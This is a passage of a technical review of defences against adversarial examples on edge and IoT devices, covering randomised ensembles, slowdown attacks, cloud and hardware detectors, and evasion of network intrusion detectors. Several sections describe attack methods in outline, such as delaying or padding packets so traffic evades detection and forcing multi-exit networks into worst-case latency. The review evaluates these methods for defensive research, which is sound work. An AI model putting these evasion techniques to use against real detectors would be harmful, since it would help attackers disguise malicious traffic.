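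Their own training method, BARRE, starts with an adversarially trained network. Each new member begins with the previous member's weights and learns from attacks on the whole randomised ensemble, including the new member. Unlike the earlier method, this gives every member some robustness. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under ARC at 8/255. Every ensemble in it runs one network per image.

| Network | Members stored | Single model | Separately trained members | BARRE |
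|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

Randomisation therefore adds three to five points with no extra arithmetic per image. Most of the gain comes from adversarially training several networks from different starting weights, without BARRE. The failure rate of the five ResNet-20 networks is still 52.65%, far above the ideal 11.6%, because most perturbations that fool one network also fool others.

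Randomisation also compares well with averaging. Four ResNet-20 networks trained with MRBoost, a method designed for averaging, kept 46.34% accuracy and needed 324 million operations per image. Four BARRE networks kept 46.44% and needed 81 million. These results are more credible than those of the earlier method because Dbouk and Shanbhag used an attack designed for randomised ensembles. However, they developed both the attack and the defence, so an independent test would still be useful.

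All these accuracies are averages over the random choice of member. If a perturbation fools one member out of five, the system misclassifies about a fifth of the frames that contain it. This may be acceptable for counting visitors, but not for a lock that opens after a single wrong answer. The lock could require several frames to agree, but it would then run several members for each decision.

### Average cost and worst-case cost

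If a share s of images stop early, the average time per image is

$$\bar T=s\,T_{\text{early}}+(1-s)\,T_{\text{full}}$$

The microcontroller could run two of its four CIFAR-10 networks first and run the other two only if the first two disagree. Two networks take 0.49 seconds and all four take 0.98. If the first two agree on 90% of images, the average time per image is 0.54 seconds. At the power draw assumed earlier, the average energy per image falls from 49 to about 27 mJ.

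Battery life depends on this average. If the camera classifies one image every ten seconds, early stopping extends its battery life from about 28 to 33 days. The improvement is modest because the sensor, radio and sleeping processor use most of the energy.

Whether a device always meets a deadline depends on the slowest image. If a door needs an answer within 0.75 seconds, one image in ten misses the deadline because it takes 0.98 seconds, even though the average is 0.54 seconds. A designer who needs every answer on time must choose hardware that can run all four networks in 0.75 seconds. Early stopping then saves energy but does not allow a cheaper processor.

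A queue can absorb an occasional slow image, but slow images tend to come together because a half-hidden visitor or a sign in heavy rain can stay in view for many frames. If frames arrive every 0.6 seconds and ten in a row need all four networks, the device falls 3.8 seconds behind. It then has to drop frames or act on old information.

### Attacks that slow the device down

An attacker can cause this worst case deliberately. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, studied multi-exit networks, which have small classifiers attached to their inner layers and stop as soon as one is confident enough. Ordinary adversarial attacks often make these networks faster, because an early classifier becomes confident in a wrong answer. Their slowdown attack instead makes every early classifier uncertain, so the image passes through the whole network.

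Hong and colleagues score the benefit of early stopping from 0, when every image needs the full network, to nearly 1, when most images stop very early. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced this score from 0.77 to 0.01 for a VGG-16 network and from 0.83 to 0.01 for MobileNet. The attack usually also caused wrong answers, but a modified version reduced VGG-16's score to 0.02 while keeping its accuracy at 81%, so someone who monitored only the answers might not notice the attack.

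Attackers with less information had less effect. Examples made on a network with a different design reduced the VGG-16 score from 0.77 to 0.63, and a single perturbation added to every image reduced it to 0.62.

The delay can be much longer if a small device sends difficult images to a server. Hong and colleagues estimated the delay for a network whose first part runs on the device and the rest in the cloud. Normally, the device sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the server, and the delay averaged about 0.5 ms. Under attack, it sent 96%, and the average rose to about 11 ms. On the harder Tiny ImageNet dataset, the device sent 67% of images even without an attack, so the attack raised the average only from 7.4 to 11 ms. These figures assume a nearby server, and a slow mobile connection would add to the delay.

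Adversarial training helped only partly. It raised the VGG-16 score under the slowdown attack from 0.01 to about 0.32, but reduced the score on ordinary images from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61, so the network was slower even without an attack. Training only on slowdown examples kept ordinary images fast, with a score of 0.74, but made the network less resistant to some attacks that cause wrong answers.

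An ensemble that stops early when its models agree has the same weakness. An attacker can slow down fork moving target defence with the unanimous rule by making just one of the first three models disagree, which is easier than fooling a majority. If each model is fooled independently 7% to 17% of the time, as in the preliminary tests of Song and colleagues, an example made on the factory network has a 20% to 43% chance of making the device run all 20 models instead of three. That is nearly seven times as much work, even if the attack fails to change the answer.

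Sardino limits the delay by running fewer members, so an attacker could try to weaken the defence instead. Adding objects that look like road signs leaves less time for each real sign, so the ensemble shrinks. A randomised ensemble avoids both problems because it always runs one member.

For devices that stop early, Hong and colleagues suggest watching for users whose inputs prevent early stopping unusually often. A camera could count how often it needs the full ensemble and raise an alarm when the number jumps, although bad weather might also cause a jump. It could also cap the number of members it runs and use a safe default, such as keeping a door locked, if they still disagree. This guarantees an answer on time, but an attacker could lock out legitimate visitors by making the members disagree.

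## Can the extra work be moved off the device's processor?

Early stopping and random selection reduce the work per image, but the device still has to store every ensemble member. A designer can instead move the extra work to a cloud server, other devices nearby or added hardware. Timing then matters more, because an alarm could arrive too late, for example after a lock has opened.

### An ensemble in the cloud

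*A secure data interaction method based on edge computing* (Miao, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes EADM, a system that uses a cloud ensemble to check the device's classifications. The device classifies an image with MobileNetV3-Small and sends a copy to the cloud, where several larger networks vote on the label. If the device's label differs from the winning label, EADM treats the image as adversarial and marks the user who supplied it as an attacker.

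An attack that succeeds with any wrong answer tends to push different networks towards different wrong answers, and the method relies on this. Miao and colleagues tested EADM on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures and 1,000 adversarial ones, with five public networks in the cloud. It detected more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than feature squeezing and a detector that compares output probabilities. EADM detected fewer attacks made with Admix, a stronger method that blends in other pictures during the search. Miao and colleagues think that most of the cloud networks then made the same mistake as the device.

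Retraining the cloud networks on adversarial examples raised the detection rate and made false alarms very rare. Each retrained network helped, though the later ones added less. These results may be too favourable, because the training examples and test attacks were made using the same small network and closely related methods. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but here the retrained networks classified nearly all of them correctly, possibly because the training and test sets shared images.

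EADM also flags ordinary mistakes. If the device classifies 80% of ordinary images correctly and the cloud 95%, they must disagree on at least 15%. The cloud is right more often when they disagree, so a device that waits for the cloud's label might as well use it.

The attacks in these tests were not designed to fool the cloud networks. But anyone can download the five public networks, add them to the attack's loss and push all six models towards the same wrong class. Miao and colleagues expect attackers to avoid targeting a particular class because such attacks rarely transfer, but an attack optimised against all six models would not need to transfer. Private cloud networks would make this attack harder, because an attacker who opens the camera would not find their weights there.

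### Delay and data volume

If an image takes B bytes and the upload speed is R bits per second, the cloud's answer arrives after

$$T=\frac{8B}{R}+T_{\text{trip}}+T_{\text{cloud}}$$

Here T_trip is the network's round-trip travel time and T_cloud is the time the ensemble needs. The link can keep up with F frames per second only if 8BF is at most R.

Suppose a camera sends ten 224 × 224-pixel colour images a second over a 10 Mbit/s upload link. The network round trip takes 50 ms, and the ensemble takes 30 ms. For the table, suppose also that JPEG compression reduces each image to 20 KB.

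| Image sent | Size | Upload time | Total delay | Link speed needed | Data per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncompressed | 151 KB | 120 ms | 200 ms | 12.0 Mbit/s | 130 GB |
| JPEG | 20 KB | 16 ms | 96 ms | 1.6 Mbit/s | 17 GB |

A new uncompressed image is ready every 100 ms but takes 120 ms to send, so after a minute the upload is 12 seconds behind. With JPEG, the answer comes back soon enough for a doorbell, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels about a metre before receiving it. A camera that sends one JPEG every ten seconds uploads only 173 MB a day.

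Sending images does not necessarily save energy either. Even for a small CIFAR-10 image, the exchange takes about 82 ms. If the radio draws half a watt throughout, it uses 41 mJ, slightly more than three extra networks would use on the microcontroller in the earlier example. Sending only the images that the device classifies with low confidence would use less data and energy, but a successful attack often produces a wrong answer with high confidence, so the device would not send those images.

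EADM gives an answer only after the cloud confirms the device's label, so if the link works, the alarm arrives before the device acts. If the link fails, the device has to wait, use its own unchecked label or fall back on a safe default. Using the unchecked label lets an attacker disable the defence by jamming the radio. Asif, Kazmi and colleagues also point out in *SHEATH* that sending data to the cloud gives a third party access to it. If privacy rules forbid a bedroom camera from sending pictures, it cannot use a cloud ensemble.

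*RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) considers systems in which the device only captures data and the cloud classifies it. The paper looks for a low-power detector because earlier detectors ran together with the classifier and needed too much computation.

### Splitting a network across devices

Nearby devices can share the work without a cloud server. Each runs one or more layers of a network and passes the resulting grids of numbers, called feature maps, to the next device. These can contain more data than the original picture. Asif and colleagues tested a digit classifier, EdgeCNN, with 32 filters in its first layer. If that layer keeps the picture's size of 28 × 28, it turns 784 values into 25,088. At one byte per value, sending them over a low-power radio link of 250 kbit/s takes 0.8 seconds.

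Splitting also gives attackers a new place to interfere. Someone who controls one device can change its feature maps directly, without altering the picture or knowing the other layers, and no perturbation budget limits the change. Asif and colleagues added noise with half the layer's standard deviation to 65% of the values in each of two layers, and EdgeCNN's accuracy fell from 98.87% to 18.43%. Reversing the signs of 95% of the values reduced it to 4.23%.

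The SHEATH defence runs on a trusted device placed after an untrusted one. It recomputes a few of the untrusted layer's feature maps from the same input and compares them with the maps it received. They should be identical, so it treats any difference as tampering. A small network then estimates the remaining maps from the recomputed ones. In EdgeCNN's third convolutional layer, which has 64 maps, SHEATH recomputed five and estimated 59. With both attacked layers protected, accuracy recovered to 97.55% when the attack added noise and 97.36% when it reversed the signs.

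Detection improves as SHEATH recomputes more maps. On a larger network, MiniVGGNet, detection accuracy rose from 89.83% with one map to 99.89% with five. But these attacks spread their changes at random. An attacker who knows which five maps SHEATH checks could leave them alone and change the others. Picking five new maps for each image would help, but an attacker who changed only ten of the 64 would still escape with probability

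$$\binom{54}{5}\Big/\binom{64}{5}\approx 0.41$$

The trusted device would also have to store the weights for all 64 maps.

SHEATH does not detect adversarial images, because every device processes such an image correctly and the recomputed maps match. Asif and colleagues argue that attacks such as PGD cannot work here because each device holds only part of the model. But an attacker could use a substitute network to make an adversarial example and show it to the camera.

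SHEATH also needs correct input for its comparison, so it can fail when two compromised devices follow each other. It checks and repairs the feature maps before the next layer runs, which is early enough to prevent a wrong action if the delay is acceptable. Asif and colleagues measured that delay in a simulation on a laptop, without physical devices or a network. Detection took 0.20 seconds and recovery 0.46, compared with 0.28 seconds for recomputing the whole layer. If a share p of inputs has been tampered with, SHEATH is faster on average only when

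$$0.2033+0.4632\,p<0.2784$$

So p must be below 16%. There is also little need to use the untrusted device if the trusted one can compute the whole layer in 0.28 seconds.

### Accelerators with a built-in detector

Added hardware can relieve the device's main processor while keeping the picture on the device. In *DNNGuard*, Wang, Hou and colleagues designed a chip that runs a classifier and a detector at the same time, with a conventional processor core for operations that the neural-network circuits do not support. Across six classifiers and three detectors, the chip was on average 1.42 times as fast as a leading accelerator. This figure compares two chips, so it does not show how much time the detector adds. Because the two networks run together, the detector's alarm can arrive with the classifier's answer if the detector is no slower than the classifier. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024)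 have since presented a successor, sDNNGuard.

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) detects adversarial images without a second neural network. It identifies the neurons that contribute most to an answer, which together are called the activation path. Before deployment, it combines the paths of correctly classified training images into a reference path for each class. If the device labels an image "cat" but the image's path differs too much from the cat reference, Ptolemy flags the image.

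The extra circuits add 5.2% to the accelerator's area. The extra time depends on the network and on how Ptolemy finds the path. The table gives the total time as a multiple of the time for classification alone.

| How Ptolemy finds the path | AlexNet, 8 layers | ResNet-18, 18 layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Backwards from the answer, ranking contributions | 12.3× | 195.4× |
| Backwards, with a fixed threshold | 1.2× | 3.2× |
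| Forwards, with a fixed threshold | 1.02× | 2.1× |

The advertised overhead of 2% therefore applies only to AlexNet. On ResNet-18, even the fastest version roughly doubles the time. Working forwards lets the chip examine one layer while it computes the next, but the chip still does the extra work, and energy use on AlexNet rose by 16%. *DNNShield* (2022) describes a later accelerator that detects attacks by randomly removing part of the network's weights at run time. It takes 1.53 to 2 times as long as an unprotected network, while the same method in software on a graphics processor adds a 15- to 25-fold overhead.

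Gan and colleagues tested Ptolemy against an adaptive attack that changes an image until its activations resemble those of an ordinary image from another class, which should also make the path look normal. Detection became less accurate as the attack included more layers, but Gan and colleagues conclude that Ptolemy withstands it. The attack is designed to match every activation, although matching which neurons count as important would be enough. They leave a direct search for matching paths to future work, so a stronger attack may exist.

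These designs require a new chip. A company that builds cameras around an ordinary microcontroller cannot add them later.

### Detecting attacks from power use

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses microcontrollers already on the market. It measures how much power the chip draws while classifying an input and looks for patterns that are unusual for the class the chip reports. The method does not need the model's weights, so it could suit a buyer who receives the model as a sealed program.

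For each class, Paul and Zuzak record the chip's power use on about 100 ordinary inputs. They measure only the network's last layer, where adversarial inputs had the clearest effect, and keep only a narrow frequency band around 26.25 MHz. One recording becomes the template for that class, and they correlate it with the others to measure how much ordinary recordings vary. When a new input arrives, AdvScan correlates its recording with the template for the predicted class and flags the input if the correlation is too unusual.

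AdvScan was tested on two boards, an STM32F303RC and an STM32L562RE, running small networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and spoken keywords. Across 318,400 inputs, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks, it missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms.

The published formula does not fit the absence of false alarms. It computes

$$t=\frac{\bar S-s_{\text{test}}}{s/\sqrt n}$$

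Here s_test is the new correlation, and S̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of n ordinary ones. With n = 100, an input half a standard deviation from the average gives a t of 5, enough to trigger the alarm. About 60% of ordinary inputs should lie at least that far from the average. The formula is suitable for testing an average, but a single new value varies much more than an average does. The program probably uses a different calculation, which other researchers would need to know to repeat the test.

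It is also surprising that AdvScan flagged no ordinary pictures that the network misclassified. Small CIFAR-10 networks misclassify roughly one ordinary picture in ten. If AdvScan responds to activity that does not fit the predicted class, it should flag some of these, unless the test included only correctly classified pictures.

The equipment consists of a 10-ohm resistor in the power supply line and a converter that turns the voltage across it into numbers. Recording a 26.25 MHz signal faithfully requires more than 52.5 million samples per second. The external converter takes 105 million, but the converters built into the two chips take only about 5 million. At that rate, the signal appears at a false, lower frequency, where it can mix with other signals. Paul and Zuzak do not report separate detection rates for the two types of converter, so the version that runs entirely on the chip needs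 its own test.

That version also uses some of the device's resources. Each recording takes 10 KB, and ten full-length templates would take 100 KB, slightly more than the weights of the CIFAR-10 network in the earlier example. Analysing a recording takes 1.65 ms, and classification and recording take about 1 ms more, for a total that Paul and Zuzak give as 2.6 ms. A full CIFAR-10 network usually takes far longer on such a chip, so the added delay would be small in comparison.

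The device can withhold its answer until AdvScan has checked it, or act immediately and receive any alarm afterwards. If a second microcontroller does the analysis, the check takes an estimated 13 ms over a fast connection (SPI) and 871 ms over a slow one (UART). A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel almost nine metres while waiting for a check over the slow connection. If it did not wait, it could act on a wrong answer before the alarm arrived.

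Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knows the alarm threshold and weakens the perturbation until the alarm stops. In 500 attempts with each attack method, the network always classified the resulting image correctly. But this attacker only changes the strength of an ordinary attack and doesn't search for an image with a normal power pattern. A stronger test would adapt the attack on Ptolemy so that the last layer's inputs match those of a real image from the wrong class. The chip would then do almost the same arithmetic in that layer for both images, so AdvScan could have little difference to measure.

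## How do combined defences perform in Internet of Things intrusion detection?

Researchers have also applied combined defences to intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic instead of images. Homes and factories often connect their cameras, sensors and machines through a gateway, a small computer that passes traffic between them and the wider network. A detector on the gateway summarises each exchange between two machines, called a flow, as a short list of numbers and labels it normal or malicious. The list in *REAL-IoT* (2025) includes the ports and protocol, the bytes and packets sent in each direction, and the duration. An attacker who controls an infected camera might use it to flood a server with requests, and would want the detector to label the flood normal.

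### Altered traffic still has to work

An attacker can change each pixel of an image separately. Traffic features have limited ranges and depend on one another, as *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) points out. Let t be the attacker's original traffic, g the program that turns traffic into features, and f the detector. The attacker looks for altered traffic t′ that solves

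$$\max_{t'}\;L\big(f(g(t')),\,\text{malicious}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad t'\in V(t),\quad C(t,t')\le B$$

V(t) is the set of traffic that follows the network protocols and still carries out the attack. C is the cost of the changes, and B is the budget. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) describes this budget in terms of extra time and traffic.

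Many studies simplify the problem by changing the features directly, which is called a feature-space attack. A problem-space attack changes the traffic itself. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) uses flow duration as an example. In feature space, the attacker just raises the number, but in practice they have to rewrite the malware so that it waits between messages.

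Feature-space changes may not match any usable traffic. If each feature is scaled to between 0 and 1 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1, a port number can shift by about 6,554, because port numbers go up to 65,535. Port 443, the usual port for secure web traffic, could then become port 6,997, where the web server is not listening. An attack might also lower the size of a 20-packet TCP flow from 1,000 bytes to 700, but 20 TCP packets sent over IPv4 need at least 800 bytes because each has at least 40 bytes of headers. Some changes would expose the attacker, such as the negative port number mentioned in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020).

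*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that turning altered features back into packets is hard enough to stop many gradient-based attacks. It also criticises existing packet-level attacks because their inventors did not check whether the altered traffic still performed its malicious function.

Attackers can realistically delay packets or pad them with extra bytes, as *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) notes. Padding only adds bytes, so it cannot shrink a suspiciously large flow. The attacker also has little control over the size of the server's replies.

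Valid changes can still let traffic evade a detector. Detectors often compute features over fixed time windows. If ten packets arrive just before a one-second window ends, slightly delaying five of them produces two windows with five packets each. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) shifted packets across such boundaries without querying the detector. This weakened detection of flows with enough packets but had almost no effect on other traffic.

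### Detectors that are already ensembles

Many intrusion detectors are ensembles of decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to a flow, such as whether it lasted less than two seconds, until it reaches a label. A random forest trains many trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used gradient boosting programs.

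These ensembles need little computation or memory. One hundred trees that each apply three tests make 300 comparisons per flow. Each tree has at most seven tests and eight leaves, so at 8 bytes per test or leaf, all 100 trees take at most 12 KB. The small CIFAR-10 network in the earlier microcontroller example takes 96 KB and needs millions of MACs.

Whether many decision trees are harder to fool than one depends on the features they use. Suppose each of 100 trees labels a flood malicious if it lasts less than a set limit, and the limits are spread evenly between one and three seconds. An attacker can get most of the trees to label a one-second flood benign by stretching it to just over two seconds, which halves the rate of requests. A single tree with a two-second limit would require the same delay. But if 60 of the trees instead rely on the destination port, which the attacker cannot change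 without missing the target, those trees will still outvote the rest however long the flood is stretched.

A tree's output changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient, and an attacker has to rely on transferred examples or queries.

### Feature squeezing with adversarial training

*RobEns* (2024) describes a two-layer hybrid defence that combines feature squeezing, which here rounds each feature to 5 bits (32 levels), with adversarial training. The experiments used three public datasets of network traffic and six models trained to distinguish between types of attack. Two of the models were ensembles of a neural network, a support vector machine and logistic regression. One combined the three outputs by voting, and the other used stacking, in which an additional model combines them.

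Two of the four attacks, FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, used a substitute model. ZOO estimates gradients from the target's scores, and HopSkipJump uses only its predicted class. The table shows the accuracy of the undefended models on one dataset, ToN-IoT:

| Model | No attack | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | ZOO | HopSkipJump |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine | 97.28% | 39.36% | 4.19% | 97.25% | 1.46% |
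| Logistic regression | 97.17% | 56.41% | 83.43% | 65.30% | 1.18% |
| Neural network | 99.97% | 59.47% | 32.57% | 63.75% | 6.50% |
| Voting ensemble | 97.95% | 57.32% | 2.83% | 97.80% | 1.51% |
| Stacked ensemble | 99.99% | 68.17% | 76.87% | 75.41% | 0.00% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 65.61% | 69.28% | 99.67% | 72.14% |

Combining three models gave no protection against the HopSkipJump attack. On another dataset, UNSW-NB15, the ensembles did worse than the neural network alone. The neural network kept 67.36% accuracy under this attack, compared with 11.14% for the voting ensemble and 7.81% for the stacked ensemble.

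The random forest resisted best, but some of its results may overstate its robustness. ZOO hardly affected the random forest or the support vector machine, yet HopSkipJump defeated the support vector machine almost completely. This pattern, which also appeared in the 8-bit networks of Costa and Pinto, suggests gradient masking. The random forest's accuracy under HopSkipJump is also 72.14% on both ToN-IoT and the third dataset, Edge-IIoT, which may be a copying error.

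With both adversarial training and feature squeezing, *RobEns* reports accuracy under attack about as high as on unaltered traffic. Accuracy on unaltered traffic mostly stayed the same, although the random forest's fell from 99% to 90% on ToN-IoT. Nearly all of the protection for the ensembles must come from adversarial training, since squeezing alone improved them by at most two points. Squeezing rounds each feature to one of 32 levels about 0.03 apart, so it cannot remove the 0.1 change used for FGSM, which moves a feature by roughly three levels.

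Adversarial training sometimes made the models more accurate on altered flows than on ordinary ones, which *RobEns* attributes to label leakage. The attack uses the correct label to compute its change, so a model can learn to recognise the label from the change. Learning this would not help against an attack that leaves a different pattern. It is unclear whether the researchers reran HopSkipJump on the finished system or reused examples made before they added the defence. They chose simple models to suit devices with limited resources, but did not measure time, memory or energy.

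### An adversarially trained ensemble of boosted trees

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, compared fifteen detectors under eight attacks. The data were 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, a collection that merges several traffic datasets. All adversarial examples came from one substitute neural network. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of altered malicious flows that a detector labels normal. Alatawi combines it with two measures of classification quality into a Robustness Index:

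$$RI=\frac{BA+F_1-ASR+1}{3}$$

Balanced accuracy (BA) is the share of each class that the detector labels correctly, averaged over the classes. The F₁ score for a class is high only if the detector finds most members of that class and raises few false alarms for it, and F₁ here is the average of these scores. The index is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for the worst possible one.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Robustness Index |
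|---|---:|---:|
| None, average of the detectors | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary ensembles | 0.52–0.60 | 0.74 (average) |
| Adversarial training, average of single detectors | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The abstract gives 0.41 instead of 0.56 for the undefended detectors, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Ordinary ensembles helped little here too. Ensembles that combined nine of the detectors by voting or stacking missed up to 98% of the flows altered with PGD. LightGBM and a small neural network each had a higher Robustness Index on its own than the ensembles did.

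Alatawi rates the adversarially trained ensemble, which combines several LightGBM models, as the strongest defence. Its attack success rate was 0.03, compared with an average of 0.25 for single detectors, but that average includes some weak detectors. A single adversarially trained LightGBM model already had an index of 0.95. If it classified flows as well as the ensemble did, its attack success rate would be about 0.11, so the ensemble's advantage over its base model is much smaller than its advantage over the average single detector.

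LightGBM may also raise more false alarms than the random forest. Before adversarial training, LightGBM's balanced accuracy was 0.96 and it caught 98% of ordinary attacks, so it must have labelled only about 94% of normal flows correctly. The same calculation gives about 99% for the random forest. On a gateway with 100,000 normal flows a day, LightGBM would raise about 6,000 false alarms and the random forest about 1,000. LightGBM may resist altered flows partly because it is more likely to label any flow malicious.

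Alatawi trained and tested the ensemble on the same eight attacks, all made with the same substitute network. The ensemble stopped every adversarial example except 27% of those made with ZOO. A second model identified with 97% accuracy which attack had produced an altered flow, so each attack evidently leaves a recognisable pattern. Alatawi changed the features directly and left attacks that respect network protocols to future work. An altered flow could therefore contain 3.7 packets, and the ensemble may have learned to spot such impossible values.

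Alatawi did not measure resource use, but the ensemble would probably fit in a gateway's memory. With three classes and 100 rounds of training, LightGBM builds 300 trees, so ten models have 3,000. At LightGBM's default limit of 31 leaves per tree, they would take about 1.5 MB. A Raspberry Pi, a small computer often used as a test gateway, has gigabytes of memory.

### The Málaga measurements

In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) measured the computing resources needed to detect adversarial examples. They studied industrial anomaly detectors, which look for faults and theft as well as attacks. They used electric-vehicle charging records and sensor readings from a model of a clean room, not network traffic.

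Adversarial examples made on a substitute network transferred to six anomaly detectors. For instance, CatBoost caught 92.1% of the charging anomalies without an attack and 74.7% when the attacker used a PGD variant with momentum at a budget of 0.21. Meskini and colleagues then tested ways to recognise the altered inputs. The table gives the range of F₁ scores across the attacks and, where the method depends on it, across the anomaly detectors:

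| Method | Charging sessions | Clean-room sensors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.09–0.17 | 0.14–0.79 |
| MANDA, a statistical method | 0.22–0.44 | 0.00–0.57 |
| Isolation forest, trained without adversarial examples | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| CatBoost, trained with adversarial examples | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |

The first three methods need either no adversarial examples made in advance by a known attack or no knowledge of the anomaly detector, but none worked reliably. On the clean-room data, rounding scored up to 0.79 with an XGBoost detector but only 0.14 with a random forest, so a designer cannot rely on it without knowing which model it will protect.

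Rounding also damaged the anomaly detectors. CatBoost's F₁ score on altered charging sessions averaged 0.77, but fell to 0.28 when the sessions were rounded first. *RobEns* reported little harm from rounding to 32 levels, so the effect probably depends on the data. If the longest charging session lasts 48 hours, 16 levels are more than three hours apart, and most ordinary sessions end up with one of a few values.

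The CatBoost detector trained with adversarial examples did far better, even against attacks left out of its training. But all four attacks use gradients from the same substitute network, so the ones left out were closely similar to those in the training data. Meskini and colleagues list the lack of other kinds of attack as a limitation.

They report that the best detectors took less than 0.1 milliseconds, used 2.5% to 3% of the processor and consumed less than 0.00004 kilowatt-hours (144 joules). A detector that used close to that much energy in 0.1 milliseconds would draw more than a megawatt, so the energy figure probably covers many inputs. The measurements came from a simulation on hardware that the paper does not name. They suggest that a tree-based detector uses little time, processing and energy, but they don't show how many flows a particular gateway could handle.

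### Attacks and hardware in the three studies

Most of the attacks were transferred from a substitute model, and no study clearly tested an attacker who adapted to the finished defence:

| Study | Attacks | Are altered inputs valid? | Adaptive attack on the defence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobEns | Two transferred, two with queries | No check reported | Unclear | None |
| Alatawi | Eight transferred | Not checked | None | None |
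| Meskini and colleagues | Four transferred | Only ranges and fixed categories | None | Simulation, hardware unnamed |

Fourteen of the sixteen attack tests therefore measure only how well adversarial examples transfer. Keeping each feature within its range, as Meskini and colleagues did, does not make the whole record valid. A 7-kilowatt charger cannot deliver more than 14 kilowatt-hours in two hours, but an attack that changes energy and duration separately could produce a session that exceeds this limit.

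A stronger test would let the attacker train a copy of the defended ensemble and search for delays and padding that evade it. The tester would then send the altered packets through a real gateway and check that the flood still reaches its target. Querying the owner's gateway is riskier for the attacker; *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* describes a setting in which the security system detects the attacker after a certain number of queries. An attacker who buys the same gateway can avoid this risk by testing on their own unit, provided the detector is not retrained on the owner's network.

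Researchers also need to measure timing on a real gateway, because the device has to collect packets and compute features before the detector can run. If classifying a flow takes 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation and ten times as long on a gateway, the gateway could classify 1,000 flows a second on one processor core. A flood with forged sender addresses can create a new flow with almost every packet, so it could overload the detector even if none of the flows evaded it.

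Some researchers have built suitable test networks. *EcoDefender* (2025) runs a hybrid anomaly detector on ten Raspberry Pi 4 computers and records delay, memory and energy. The test traffic combines recorded normal flows with replayed floods and scans, so the results measure ordinary detection, not resistance to adversarial changes. *REAL-IoT* uses an isolated network with five Raspberry Pi computers and a smart speaker to test a different type of detector against adversarial attacks.

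No known peer-reviewed study has measured a combined defence on a gateway in everyday use. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) presents a design for blocking malicious traffic at the gateway, but leaves the overhead of feature extraction, classification and memory on a Raspberry Pi to future experiments.

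## At equal cost, does a combined defence beat one robust model?

In Alatawi's tests, the adversarially trained ensemble performed far better than the average single detector but only slightly better than a single adversarially trained LightGBM model. Ensembles of image classifiers can also look better than they are when they are compared with weak single models. A device has a fixed amount of memory and time, so an ensemble should have to beat the best single model that uses the same amount.

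### What has to be equal

A fair comparison gives both systems the same number of stored weights, MACs per image and training passes. It then measures each system's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under the same adaptive attack, adjusted to the ensemble's combining rule so that the ensemble doesn't face a weaker attack.

Widening a single network is a simple way to match an ensemble's size and compute. The weights and MACs of a convolutional network grow roughly with the square of the number of channels per layer, so an ensemble of M networks has about as many of both as one network √M times as wide. For three members, the single network would be about 1.73 times as wide as each member.

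Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, came close to this test on CIFAR-10. Their basic network was a Wide ResNet with about 36 million weights. The larger single network was 1.5 times as wide, so it had about 2.25 times as many weights, slightly more than a pair of basic networks. Adversarial training used a seven-step attack and the same number of updates for every model. The last column gives accuracy after 500 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255:

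| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One network | Ordinary | 95% | 4% |
| Two networks | Ordinary | 95% | 2% |
| One network | Adversarial | 84% | 44% |
| One wider network | Adversarial | 85% | 47% |
| Two networks | Adversarial, separately | – | 47% |
| Two networks | Adversarial, jointly | 87% | 52% |

The jointly trained pair is 48 points more robust than an undefended network, 8 points more than one adversarially trained network half its size, and 5 points more than the wider network. Only the 5-point difference shows the benefit of using the extra computation for a second member rather than a wider network.

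A short attack would also have been misleading, because the ordinary pair's accuracy was 38% after 20 steps of PGD but 2% after 500.

### Training the ensemble as one model

The two adversarially trained pairs have the same structure and the same running cost. In separate training, each network learns from adversarial examples made against itself. In joint training, the attack targets the averaged output, and both networks learn from the result:

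$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M}\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\bar p(x),y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\bar p(x+\delta),y)\Big],\qquad \bar p=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m$$

Here p_m is the list of class probabilities from member m. Separate training does not include a search for images that fool the average of these probabilities, which probably explains why the separately trained pair was no more robust than the wider network.

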